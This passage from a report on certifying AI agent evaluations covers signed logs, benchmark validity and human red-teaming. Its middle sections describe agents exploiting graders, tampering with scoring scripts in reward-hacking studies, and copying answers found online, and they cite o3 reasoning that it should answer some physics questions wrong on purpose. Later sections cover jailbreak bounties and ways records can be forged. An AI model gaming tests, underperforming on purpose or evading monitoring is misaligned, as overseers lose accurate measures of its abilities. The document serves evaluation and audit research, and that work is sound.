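Even when the right party holds the signing key, a signature covers only the entries that exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a law firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent to an outside address in March. The agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes every check, but it lists three such emails while the mail gateway, which another team runs, lists four. The extra email may have bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry for it, or a person may have used the agent's account.

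The log has integrity, which means that nobody has changed its entries since they were signed. But Zhao proves that a log can't establish that it is complete. The proof assumes that the audited party writes the log and may leave actions out, and it compares two possible histories. In one, every email had approval. In the other, the agent sent one more email without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both, including its hashes. Any rule based only on this log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and a verdict that the evidence supports the firm's claim would be false in the second. A careful auditor therefore can't give that verdict from the log alone. Depositing the log's hash with an outside party doesn't help, because the deposit covers only the entries that the firm submits.

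Disproving the claim takes much less evidence, since one authenticated email is enough if a complete record of approvals contains none for it. Similarly, one entry recording forbidden help can disqualify a test run, though innocent entries can't show that nobody helped, however many there are.

Proofs of the model's steps fill part of this gap. Suppose the registry's reply contained a hint and the Operator deletes that reply from the published record. The model's next input still contains it, so the consistency check fails. The check can't detect events that never reach the model as text. For example, an engineer might log in to the container at step 60 and correct the faulty file, and the agent would only notice that its tests now pass.

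### The 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment to show that a chained log can verify and still be false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding harness, and made it write a false record as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain flagged none of these 28 omissions and fabrications, while an outside log flagged all of them.

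The hash chain could hardly have flagged anything, since the harness hashed the false text immediately after writing it. The experiment confirms what the design of a hash chain implies. Dai and colleagues call it the easiest of their tests because they knew in advance what was false.

They also found unintended gaps in the records. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Of 28 unmodified SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5, 19 had records missing calls the model had made. An honest Operator could publish such a record without knowing it was incomplete. None of the sixteen agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the runtime.

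Careful reading often misses tampering. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, then asked three language models and a panel of people whether someone had tampered with the records they were shown. The model that best distinguished altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. The people, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%. A Verifier who only reads the published trace would probably miss more than half of such changes.

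### A recorder on every path

The outside log that exposed all 28 false records captures activity at two points that a harness can't avoid. One process stores every request to the model and every reply. Another logs every program that starts in the environment and every file that changes. A script then compares this log with the harness's record. Anything missing from the harness's record is an omission, and anything found only there is a fabrication or a rewritten entry.

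| Test | False records exposed | Genuine records flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| aider writes a false record | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| New runs in five record formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Another company's model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Attacker who knows the rules | 65 of 100 | Not measured |

The second row's count of one mistake is too favourable, because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exceptions after seeing those records. With only the exceptions named beforehand, the script flagged 37 of the 115 records. The third row is the fairest test. In the last row, a language model that had the rules tried to write false entries that would pass. It succeeded only by repeating genuine sentences, which worked all 35 times. A one-line correction to the script stopped this, but the corrected script flagged 2 of 21 genuine records in one format.

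Recording only the model's messages wouldn't be enough. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed any failing test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, a forgery of the kind an Operator might use. The log of model messages therefore contained the false result. The environment log contained the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, which exposed the forgery in all 11 runs where a test had failed. But an exit code wouldn't reveal a doctored release note or a more helpful customer. To catch those, the recorder would have to store the text itself, or its hash, at the point where the tool produces it.

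The comparison finds all omissions only if every action must pass through the recorder. Dai and colleagues confined 84 of their runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no connection got around it. In the shop test, the recorder would also have to cover administrator logins to the container and any other route to its files. Zhao likewise says that a second log is necessary but that something more is needed, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

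The Operator mustn't control the recorder either. Dai and colleagues didn't trust the harness but assumed that whoever ran the sandbox was honest. To check that assumption, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from these 84 runs, and every copy matched the log exactly. But when a developer tests its own model, it is also the provider, so those copies aren't independent. An auditor should run the recorder, or it should run in an enclave, as Omega's log is meant to.

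### Existence, content and order

Keita and Homan (2026) turn these requirements into a proposed standard in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. Nonrepudiation is a computer security term meaning that someone can't later deny having done something. Keita and Homan want authors to attach a signed record that ties the numbers in a paper to the computation that produced them. They extend the idea to agents, including those under evaluation.

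The parties begin by agreeing on a designation, a rule that states which actions the record must contain, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the launching of further agents. For each of these actions, the record has to provide three guarantees:

- **Existence:** nobody can later deny that the action took place or that this agent performed it.
- **Content:** nobody can later claim that its inputs or outputs were different.
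- **Order:** nobody can later move it to another position in the run.

The record must also be complete. Keita and Homan require a design in which an action can't take effect until its entry exists. Telling the agent to log its own actions doesn't meet this requirement, because a software fault or a dishonest Operator could skip the entry.

Their tool, K-Veritas, follows this plan. A server signs an opening entry with the designation, the session's identity and the start time. A recording program adds each designated action to a hash chain before the action takes effect, and the server signs the last link. The Operator never holds the signing key. For ordinary experiments, K-Veritas also registers every run at its end, including failed ones, but it can't register runs made without it.

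The server receives only hashes, which keeps the data private but means the server can't distinguish a true record from an invented one. The signature is therefore only as reliable as the recording program, which runs on the researcher's own computer. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a modified operating system could feed the program false readings. They argue that inventing a result now takes only a text editor, and that with K-Veritas it would take a real computation or a compromised operating system. That should deter a careless or hurried author, but a developer with a large engineering team could modify an operating system without much trouble, so the recorder would need to run in an enclave during an evaluation. They name hardware-backed attestation as their next step.

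The content guarantee covers what the recorder observed, but it doesn't show that the source can be trusted. If the tool server falsely reports a timeout, the record preserves the false report.

If the designation lists only the agent's own actions, the record will show that the agent ran an installation check, but not that the script then repaired the delivery fault. For the shop test, the designation should therefore include every change to the repository's files, whichever program or person makes it.

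## Does a certified run mean that the score is valid?

Suppose the shop test runs as the earlier sections recommend, and an auditor signs a complete record of it. The agent can't find the fault, so it changes the software to charge 6 euros for every delivery. All the sample orders in the test script happen to cost 6 euros to deliver, so the script reports a pass. Every certificate is genuine, but the shop now charges the wrong price for many other orders.

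The run took place as recorded, but the score isn't valid, because the pass doesn't mean the agent can repair such faults. Several studies from 2026 found serious problems with the validity of widely used benchmarks.

### Scores that the agent can set

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that searches benchmarks for ways to score without doing the tasks. A coding agent first maps how the evaluation works and where the tested agent's output reaches the grader. It then looks for eight known classes of flaw, writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

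The researchers audited ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena. They found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. Some benchmarks stored the answers in files the agent could read. Others had graders that executed text written by the agent, or matched answers so loosely that one long list of guesses passed many tasks.

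In one coding benchmark, the agent and the grader used the same sandbox one after the other. The grader wrote the score to a file, which the benchmark then read. The agent could also write to that file and make its own number the one that counted. An enclave would have signed that score. The hashes of the image and the grader would also have matched the published ones, because the flaw was part of the published design. A separate, attested grader would prevent this.

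BenchJack shows what an agent could do but doesn't measure how often agents do it. Wang and colleagues also cite a real case, in which the model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. For about a quarter of its correct answers, it had copied the official fixes from the repository's history.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents tamper when nobody tells them to. The agents had to improve a machine-learning model and could edit any file in the workspace, including the script that computed the model's test score. They tampered with the scoring in half of the runs. When the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of the script outside the workspace, successful tampering fell to zero. This protection increased the median running time by 25 to 31%.

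The figure of one half may not apply to current agents. The experiment used two small, older models on three tasks and counted any edit to the scoring script, even a careless one, as an attempt. Half the runs came from each of two kinds of agent, so the figure would also be one half if one kind always edited the script and the other never did.

Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks that show the limits of a locked grader. With the grader locked, an attack that read the test data during training still succeeded every time. Blocking access to the test data stopped that attack but left an unlocked grader open to tampering. Only the two protections together stopped both kinds of attack. A certificate that contains the grader's hash therefore doesn't show that the agent had no access to the answers.

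Benchmark authors can repair many of these flaws, but one round of repairs is rarely enough. In the BenchJack study, the first patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but a new audit found others, and only four patches reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The researchers continued with the four benchmarks with the soundest designs. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in those benchmarks were exploitable, and none were in WebArena or OSWorld. A certificate should therefore name the benchmark's version, because an unrepaired version also has a genuine hash.

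The checklist that Wang and colleagues published with BenchJack includes a test that a Verifier could easily request, in which the Operator runs an agent that submits nothing. Any task on which this agent scores above zero has a faulty grader. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in WildClawBench, where an empty submission earned full marks. But the test wouldn't reveal the writable score file, because an agent that does nothing never writes to it.

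The certificate can create a weakness if it gives the agent too much information. Shao and colleagues constructed a test in which a visible setting determined the environment's random numbers. The agent tried about 200,000 seeds, found the one that matched its first observation, and then chose the best option in every round. An Operator who attests the seeds should therefore publish only a commitment to them until the run ends.

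### Four checks on recorded passes

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, took results that benchmarks had already recorded and examined whether anyone should believe them. A result had to pass four checks:

1. The benchmark's own grader confirms a full pass when it runs again on the saved output.
2. The trace shows that the agent worked out its answer, and didn't invent it or copy it from somewhere.
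3. The agent's closing message contains no serious false claim of success.
4. Five runs of the task all end in the same band, which may be pass, partial or fail.

The first three checks need only saved files, while the fourth needs new runs or existing repeats. Language models help label the evidence for some checks, but fixed rules produce every verdict. The study covered five agents on each of two benchmarks: Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

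| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Passes that cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |
| Lowest and highest share for one agent | 7.7% and 40.0% | 10.5% and 57.4% |
| Passes that cleared checks 1 and 4 | 34 | 90 |
| Tasks that changed band over five runs, by agent | 18 to 46% | 27 to 42% |

A pass that fails a check may still be genuine. For example, a pass counts as unconfirmed and fails the first check if nobody can rerun the task's grader offline. Excluding such tasks raises the share for Agents' Last Exam only from 22.6% to 25.7%, so this rule explains little of the loss.

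The second check can also miss invented answers. To test it, Sediqin and colleagues planted correct answers in runs that had passed the check. The check caught 36 of 38 answers that appeared in the output without any source, but only 2 of 45 that a program had written. So an agent that puts an invented number into a script and runs it will usually pass.

An attested grader would help with part of the first check. For each agent on Agents' Last Exam, between two and nine recorded passes became failures when the researchers reran the grader. An attestation could rule out the possibility that the original run used different grading code. It wouldn't help with the second check, because a hardware signature is valid whether the number it covers was calculated or invented.

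### One certified run is one sample

A certificate for one successful run looks the same whether the agent always passes the task or passes it once in five attempts. In repeated runs of 87 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. An Operator that published only the best run for each task could have certified a pass on any of the 24.

Measured instability also varies between series of runs. Sediqin and colleagues report two series with the same model. In the first, 25.3% of the 87 tasks changed band. The second covered 50 of those tasks, and 23 of them (46.0%) changed band, compared with about 13 if the rate had matched the first series. They note that a verdict from five runs is itself a sample.

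The average over a whole benchmark varies less than the result on a single task. On Agents' Last Exam, recorded passes tended to score lower when repeated and recorded failures tended to score higher, as one would expect if some runs had been lucky and others unlucky. These changes nearly cancelled out over all tasks. Still, Sediqin and colleagues cite work by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus in which single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 percentage points, depending on the run selected. A certified lead of two points over a competitor may therefore be due to chance.

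Single results matter more in tests of dangerous abilities, where one successful break-in may decide whether a developer adds safeguards. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, it succeeds $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$, which is about 5% for $p = 0.55$ and $k = 5$. Five certified successes out of five are therefore compatible, at the usual 5% level, with a success rate as low as 55%. Twenty out of twenty would raise this lower bound to 86%.

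An auditor should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, have all of them certified, and publish the failures with the successes. Repeating runs takes much less computation in an enclave than with cryptographic proofs.

### Answers found by searching

An agent with web access may find the answer to a test question online. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents found the solutions to security challenges in blog posts or opened the benchmark's dataset on a public site. A Web Proof would authenticate such a page, but it would not show that the agent should have had the answer.

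Shao and colleagues found this on a large scale in Frontier Science, a benchmark in which agents are meant to work out scientific results for themselves. They flagged 331 of 494 passing traces (67%), mostly because the agent had found the original paper and copied its solution. When they checked the method against 53 hand-labelled traces, 29 of its 31 flags were correct, but it missed 9 of 38 copied solutions, so the real share may be higher. In a subset they examined by hand, traces that closely matched the original paper scored 0.850 on average, and the others 0.403.

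An answer in the trace doesn't prove that the score depended on it, because the agent might have solved the task anyway. Luo and Peng (2026) tested this in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* by giving a model the same question with no additional source, with a source that contained the correct answer, and with a matching source that contained a wrong one. Three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters succeeded 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points more often with the correct source than with the wrong one, so many of their successes depended on the supplied answer.

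Access to answers can also hide differences between models. Without the additional source, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 5.0 points higher than the 14-billion-parameter version. When both had the correct source, the larger model scored 0.6 points lower, a difference too small to show that the order had changed. Luo and Peng inserted the answers themselves, so their results don't show how often agents find answers in ordinary tests.

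An auditor could apply the same method to a certified run by changing one value on a copied page and repeating the task. This may work better than searching the trace for the answer. When Luo and Peng split the answer between two sources, the models still benefited, but a detector that searched for the question and answer together in a single source no longer identified these cases.

Blocking the web isn't always the right remedy. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, recommend different rules for different tests. If the benchmark hosts its own websites, the evaluator can allow connections only to those. If searching the live web is part of the task, the evaluator should date the tasks and log every source the agent retrieves. In a test on a company's internal systems, the evaluator should check whether the internal search index contains the answers.

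### When the environment differs from its description

In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that some supposedly isolated evaluations had had live internet access. If the attestation had included the network rules, with their list of permitted destinations, anyone who compared them with the evaluation's description would have seen that the environment was open. Someone still has to make that comparison, because the hardware signs misconfigured environments as well as correct ones.

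A strict list wouldn't have been enough either, because it shows which addresses the agent may contact but not whether the machine at an address belongs to the test or to an unrelated company. If a firewall outside the enclave enforces the rules, the enclave's attestation doesn't cover them. Agents can also get past the rules through a permitted service, as they did with the package mirror in OpenAI's tests, so the auditor also needs the traffic log.

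An auditor could also test isolation directly by having a program inside the enclave try to reach several outside addresses before the run starts. One successful connection would disprove the claim of isolation, but failed attempts would support it only weakly, since another route might be open.

### Failures caused by the test

A score can also be too low. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks for agents that use browsers and desktop programs, and judged that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the grader had rejected a correct solution. In the other seven the task was broken. One, for example, asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The 15.3% estimate is rough. Two human groups and two language models reviewed the 104 cases selected for closer checking, and their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts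 ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The study didn't examine recorded successes.

Kirgis and colleagues found a much higher rate of errors in the airline part of tau-bench, with errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. They first searched for tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse. They then gave two language models the instructions, the trace and the expected answer, but not the recorded result, and asked whether the agent's work was correct. Finally, they checked each question by hand. Nine expected answers contradicted the airline's policy, eight tasks gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

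Removing the faulty tasks, which were half of the total, raised the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the removed tasks was therefore only 1.6%. The manual check for faults is the most important part of the analysis, because removing half of the tasks would almost double the score if agents nearly always failed that half, whether the tasks were faulty or merely hard.

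The corrected score still left out behaviour that matters to customers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but when some simulated customers pressed the agent to break the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. A company choosing between the two would need the traces to learn this, because a certificate of the scores would not show it.

A model may also fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a trace in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should get some wrong. A proof of the model's steps would confirm that o3 produced every word, but an auditor would have to read the reasoning to discover that the low score understated its ability.

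### Evidence for later audits

Supporters of attestation can accept all these findings and still argue that attestation makes such audits more reliable. An auditor who works from saved traces and outputs has to trust whoever saved them. For Terminal-Bench, Sediqin and colleagues used runs from a public leaderboard and had no control over the harness or settings. An Operator expecting an audit could delete from the trace the web page its agent copied an answer from, or replace an unstable series of runs with a better one. If an outside party had fixed a complete record at the time of the run, the altered files would not match it.

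A fixed record is also useful when someone discovers a fault in the benchmark months later. An auditor can run a corrected grader on the same output without repeating the test, and the Operator can't substitute improved files. The original certificate remains true of the old grader, and the new result can refer to the same run.

This works only if the record contains what the auditor needs. Shao and colleagues keep the task's rules, the full trace, the submitted files and the grader's output. For each tool call, they keep the command, the files or web addresses involved and, where available, the time. To measure how much a shortcut raised the score, they also need a comparable result obtained without the shortcut. If an attestation covers only the final score and a few hashes, an auditor cannot answer most of these questions from it.

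Checking the scores of agents that use graphical programs can require screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed them from the traces, one of their two language-model judges changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and the other changed 13. The judges also detected fewer wrongly rejected solutions, with one dropping from 14 to 8 and the other from 10 to 6. A signed text log can therefore contain everything it was designed to record and still lack the evidence needed to overturn a verdict.

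A hash can show that a file is the original, but it can't recover a file that the Operator has deleted. The auditor therefore needs its own copy, perhaps encrypted, or an enforceable promise that the Operator will keep one. Developers may refuse to publish traces because they contain trade secrets, private data or test questions that future models could learn. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. A redacted file no longer matches the hash of the whole file, but if the record contains a separate hash for each entry, the auditor can still check the unredacted entries.

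The audit itself can be wrong. A trace may be a million tokens long, so language models often do the first reading, and they make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one defined behaviour in a finished trace is still easier than carrying out the task. They recommend writing down the exact criteria and comparing the model's labels with human ones on traces not used to develop them. If the record is fixed, a second auditor can apply different criteria to the same run and see whether the conclusion holds.

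## What can be certified when the testers are people?

An auditor can regrade an old trace as often as necessary but can't rerun a human tester. People have several roles in evaluations. Red-teamers search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Trial participants attempt a task with or without a model so that researchers can measure how much the model helps. Human graders decide whether a reply was harmful or a piece of work was correct.

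South and colleagues remark that an Operator could include red-teaming in a proof. This works for the model's replies, because each one is ordinary inference. The tester's messages enter the proof as input, like a web page, and there is no reference copy to compare them with.

### What the record of a session can contain

Suppose the online shop wants its agent to talk to customers, and an auditor hires 50 red-teamers to try to make it reveal other people's addresses. If the agent runs in an enclave, the attestation for each session can cover:

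- the weights hash, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) and the safeguards around the model
- the whole transcript, with the time of every message
- the tester's instructions and the behaviour that counts as a finding
- the tester's credential
- the rubric that the grader will apply, fixed before the session starts

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme in which Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Filters checked the model's input and output. One entry seemed to succeed, but an error in the serving software had let through some text that the output filter had flagged. Hashes of the model and the filters would have matched throughout, so the attestation also has to cover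 the software that connects them. It should include the filters' thresholds too, because this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and its results are weak evidence about a product with looser settings.

Some tests hide the model's identity. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants attacked 13 models whose displayed names the organisers had randomised for each person, to reduce bias in the choice of target. Showing participants a hash of each model's weights would undo this. The organisers could instead publish a cryptographic commitment to the hash, with fresh randomness for each session, and open it after the contest.

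Attested transcripts could settle some disputes about findings. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only public information. A signed transcript would have shown which outputs came from the model, but not whether those outputs would help a criminal.

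### What the record leaves out

For the qualities that matter most in a tester, a Verifier has to rely on institutions.

| What an attestation can't show | Institutional substitute | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Recruitment records, a qualifying test | Success against older systems may not carry over |
| Effort | Supervision, attendance and activity logs | A tester can be present, or keep typing, without trying |
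| Independence from the developer | Conflict-of-interest rules, disclosure of payments | Testers may hope for more work from the developer |
| No help from other tools | Supervised rooms, locked devices, blocked websites | People go home, or carry a second phone |
| Honest judgement | A second grader who hasn't seen the first verdict | Both may share a bias or a bad rubric |

Testers' skill can greatly affect how many findings they produce. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the security research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares 1,000 randomly assembled attacks with 500 guided by experts. Against Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones 385, or about 12 times as many per attack. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231, or about 26 times as many per attack. A certificate that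 gives only the number of attacks would not show this difference.

Recruitment records help, but they describe the people invited, who may not be the people who did the work. Anthropic received 800 applications for the bounty and invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgement. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, which they define as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the filters at least three times.

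To estimate effort, they divided time into short intervals and counted each one in which a tester contacted the system. They then calibrated the total against hours that testers reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high. An enclave could sign the underlying log, but that would not make the estimate much better. With five-minute intervals, a tester who sent one idle message every five minutes would appear to work continuously, and an afternoon spent planning on paper would not be counted.

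Independent testers are hard to find in a small industry. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that tested 22 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor it, and their own models were among those tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was also a sponsor. The contest ran on Gray Swan's platform, Arena. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, about 15,000 security specialists use Arena, Gray Swan's customers include most of the leading laboratories, and one of its founders sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A Verifier should know about these ties, which a hardware signature won't record, although they don't show that anyone suppressed a finding.

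Whether outside help is a problem depends on the test. Some participants in the bounty used other language models to develop their attacks, as real attackers would. In a trial that compares people with and without a model, such help would spoil the comparison.

Graders are the last source of doubt. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring entries in the bounty mostly exploited the scoring rubric rather than defeating the filters. Their grader was a language model, so an auditor could attest it and run it again with a better rubric. With human graders, an enclave can at least record each grader's verdict before showing them the other's, so that the second can't copy the first. Their raw agreement can still mislead. If two graders each mark 5% of replies as harmful at random, they will agree on 90.5% of replies, but the second will confirm only 5% of the first one's harmful verdicts.

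### Proof that a tester is a person

Fifty accounts in a red-teaming contest may belong to fifty people, one person or a script. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) discusses a tool for telling people from machines online. As *Personhood Credentials* (2025) explains, an issuer checks that someone is a real person, in some systems by scanning the iris, and gives them a digital credential. The user can then prove to a service provider that they hold a valid credential without disclosing any personal information. Systems that also check uniqueness try to prevent one person from appearing as several.

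In the shop's test, the auditor could require such a proof at the start of each session and bind it to the transcript. If the issuer had issued credentials correctly, the count of testers would be reliable. The credential's owner could still log in and let a colleague or a language model do the typing. Repeated checks during the session would make lending a credential less convenient, but the owner could stay nearby and answer them.

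A credential showing that a tester is a real person doesn't show that the tester is independent, because the developer's own employees would also qualify for one. A university or contest platform could issue further credentials, such as one for passing a qualifying test, and the tester could prove they hold one without giving a name. The Verifier would then depend on that issuer's standards. Conflicts of interest are harder to check anonymously, because someone has to compare the tester's name with the developer's payments.

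### When nobody finds a flaw

A finding is much easier to verify than the absence of one. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that OpenAI's bounty for hijacked agents requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. An auditor with the prompt and the same system can try it five times, and a finding that just meets this standard would fail all five about 3% of the time. If the testers find nothing, the auditor has nothing to repeat, so the Verifier has to judge the result by how hard they looked.

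The usual calculation assumes that testers find flaws at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, independently of one another. The probability of finding none in $H$ hours is then

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda H}.$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda H} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{H} \approx \frac{3}{H}.$$

If testers work for 3,000 hours without finding a flaw, the bound is one flaw per 1,000 hours. If only 300 of those hours were real effort, the signed log would still show 3,000, but the correct bound would be one flaw per 100 hours. An attacker who works for 100 hours would have at most a 10% chance of success under the first bound and at most a 63% chance under the second.

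Developers publish results of this kind. SecurityWeek reports that an external bounty on Fable 5 ran for over 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, which gives a bound of about 0.003 per hour. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that testers spent 1,736 hours on a later version of Anthropic's filters without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives a bound of 0.0017 per hour. The testers found one lesser but still serious vulnerability. With one finding, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the bound for vulnerabilities at least that serious is 0.0027 per hour.

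These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The rate is the same in every hour and for every tester.
- The system stays the same throughout.
- Testers report every flaw they find, and the graders recognise it.
- Future attackers are no better than the testers.

People who adapt break the first assumption almost by definition. They learn which attempts fail and build on partial successes, so their hundredth hour may be far more productive than their first. Cunningham and colleagues give self-reported discovery times of 27 hours on average for four universal jailbreaks of an older system, and 100 hours for the only one for a stronger system. Suppose a flaw takes any competent tester 30 hours to find. Three hundred testers who each work 10 hours will miss it, while 30 testers who each work 100 hours will probably find it. Both groups log 3,000 hours, so the formula gives them the same bound.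 A certificate should therefore report the hours per tester as well as the total.

Testers may also copy each other. If everyone starts with the same published techniques, much of the later work repeats attempts that have already failed. Some may withhold a discovery because a criminal buyer or next year's contest might pay more.

The assumption about future attackers has already failed in practice. Red-teamers in Anthropic's bounty found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the filters. Experts outside the bounty found some, though Cunningham and colleagues report that they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

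The calculation suits FAR.AI's random attacks better, because a program draws each one from the same pool regardless of how earlier attacks fared. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,000, so at most 0.3% of such attacks would work against either. This bound applies only to attacks from that pool, not to new ones that people invent later.

### A public contest with 339 participants

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude with filters against questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and estimates that they spent 3,700 hours, an average of about 11 hours each, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did over the next two days, and Anthropic judged that one of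 them had found a universal jailbreak.

If the hours were spread evenly, about 2,640 had passed without a complete success by the end of the fifth day, and the formula would have given an upper bound of one success per 880 hours. Even at that rate, the remaining 1,060 hours would have produced only 1.2 successes on average, with about a 3% probability of four or more. The hours probably weren't spread evenly, because Anthropic announced prizes on the third day. A constant success rate was implausible anyway, because the contest had eight levels and nobody could reach the last one in the first few minutes.

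An attestation could have shown that the model and filters stayed the same for all seven days, as Anthropic says they did. It could also have certified the time and text of every chat and the version of the automatic grader. The grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if regraded. With signed transcripts, an outsider could repeat that calculation.

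The attestation couldn't have shown how many people were behind the 339 accounts or how hard they tried. It also couldn't have replaced Anthropic's judgement that, under the contest's rules, one of the four winners' jailbreaks was universal, one was borderline and two were not universal. An independent panel should make that decision because a developer has an interest in a low count of universal jailbreaks, although Anthropic did publish the unfavourable result and pay all four winners. Contests continue to grow, and Gray Swan's relaunched Arena offers $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

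### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could also misuse to make a virus. The trial used harmless materials. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

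Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference isn't significant, but this is only weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

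An attestation would have helped identify the models, because they changed during the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The models also ran without safety classifiers, the filters that may block such questions for ordinary customers. Each developer would have had to attest its own models, but the researchers could have attested the chat logs and the firewall rules that blocked language models for the internet group.

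Parts of the trial could already be checked without an enclave. An independent statistician assigned people to groups with a program that took its random seed from a public beacon run by NIST, the US standards institute. The researchers had registered in advance which of the beacon's time-stamped numbers they would use, so nobody could try several assignments and keep a favourable one. After the trial, but before they learned who was in which group, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production. A time-stamped hash of each version of the rules could prove that order of events.

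Certification couldn't prove that the assessors still didn't know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues relied on procedure for this. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, two coordinators who had no part in the assessment collected them, and staff mixed samples from both groups before testing. Instruments then counted cells or measured DNA, which left little room for a grader's opinion. Each instrument could have signed its readings, but a signature on a cell count doesn't show who prepared the cells.

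The researchers also had to trust participants to follow the rules outside the sessions. The rules forbade homework and barred the internet group from using language models. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in that group admitted occasionally using AI tools for help with the study. Removing them didn't change any conclusion, but others may have kept quiet, and hidden use would make the two groups look more alike. Effort also varied. In the group with models, each person's total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, although heavier users did no better at growing cells.

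Hong and colleagues disclose that two funders each had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. Readers have to decide how much weight to give that statement when judging the study's independence, as they would with a drug trial.

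### Recording testers without exposing them

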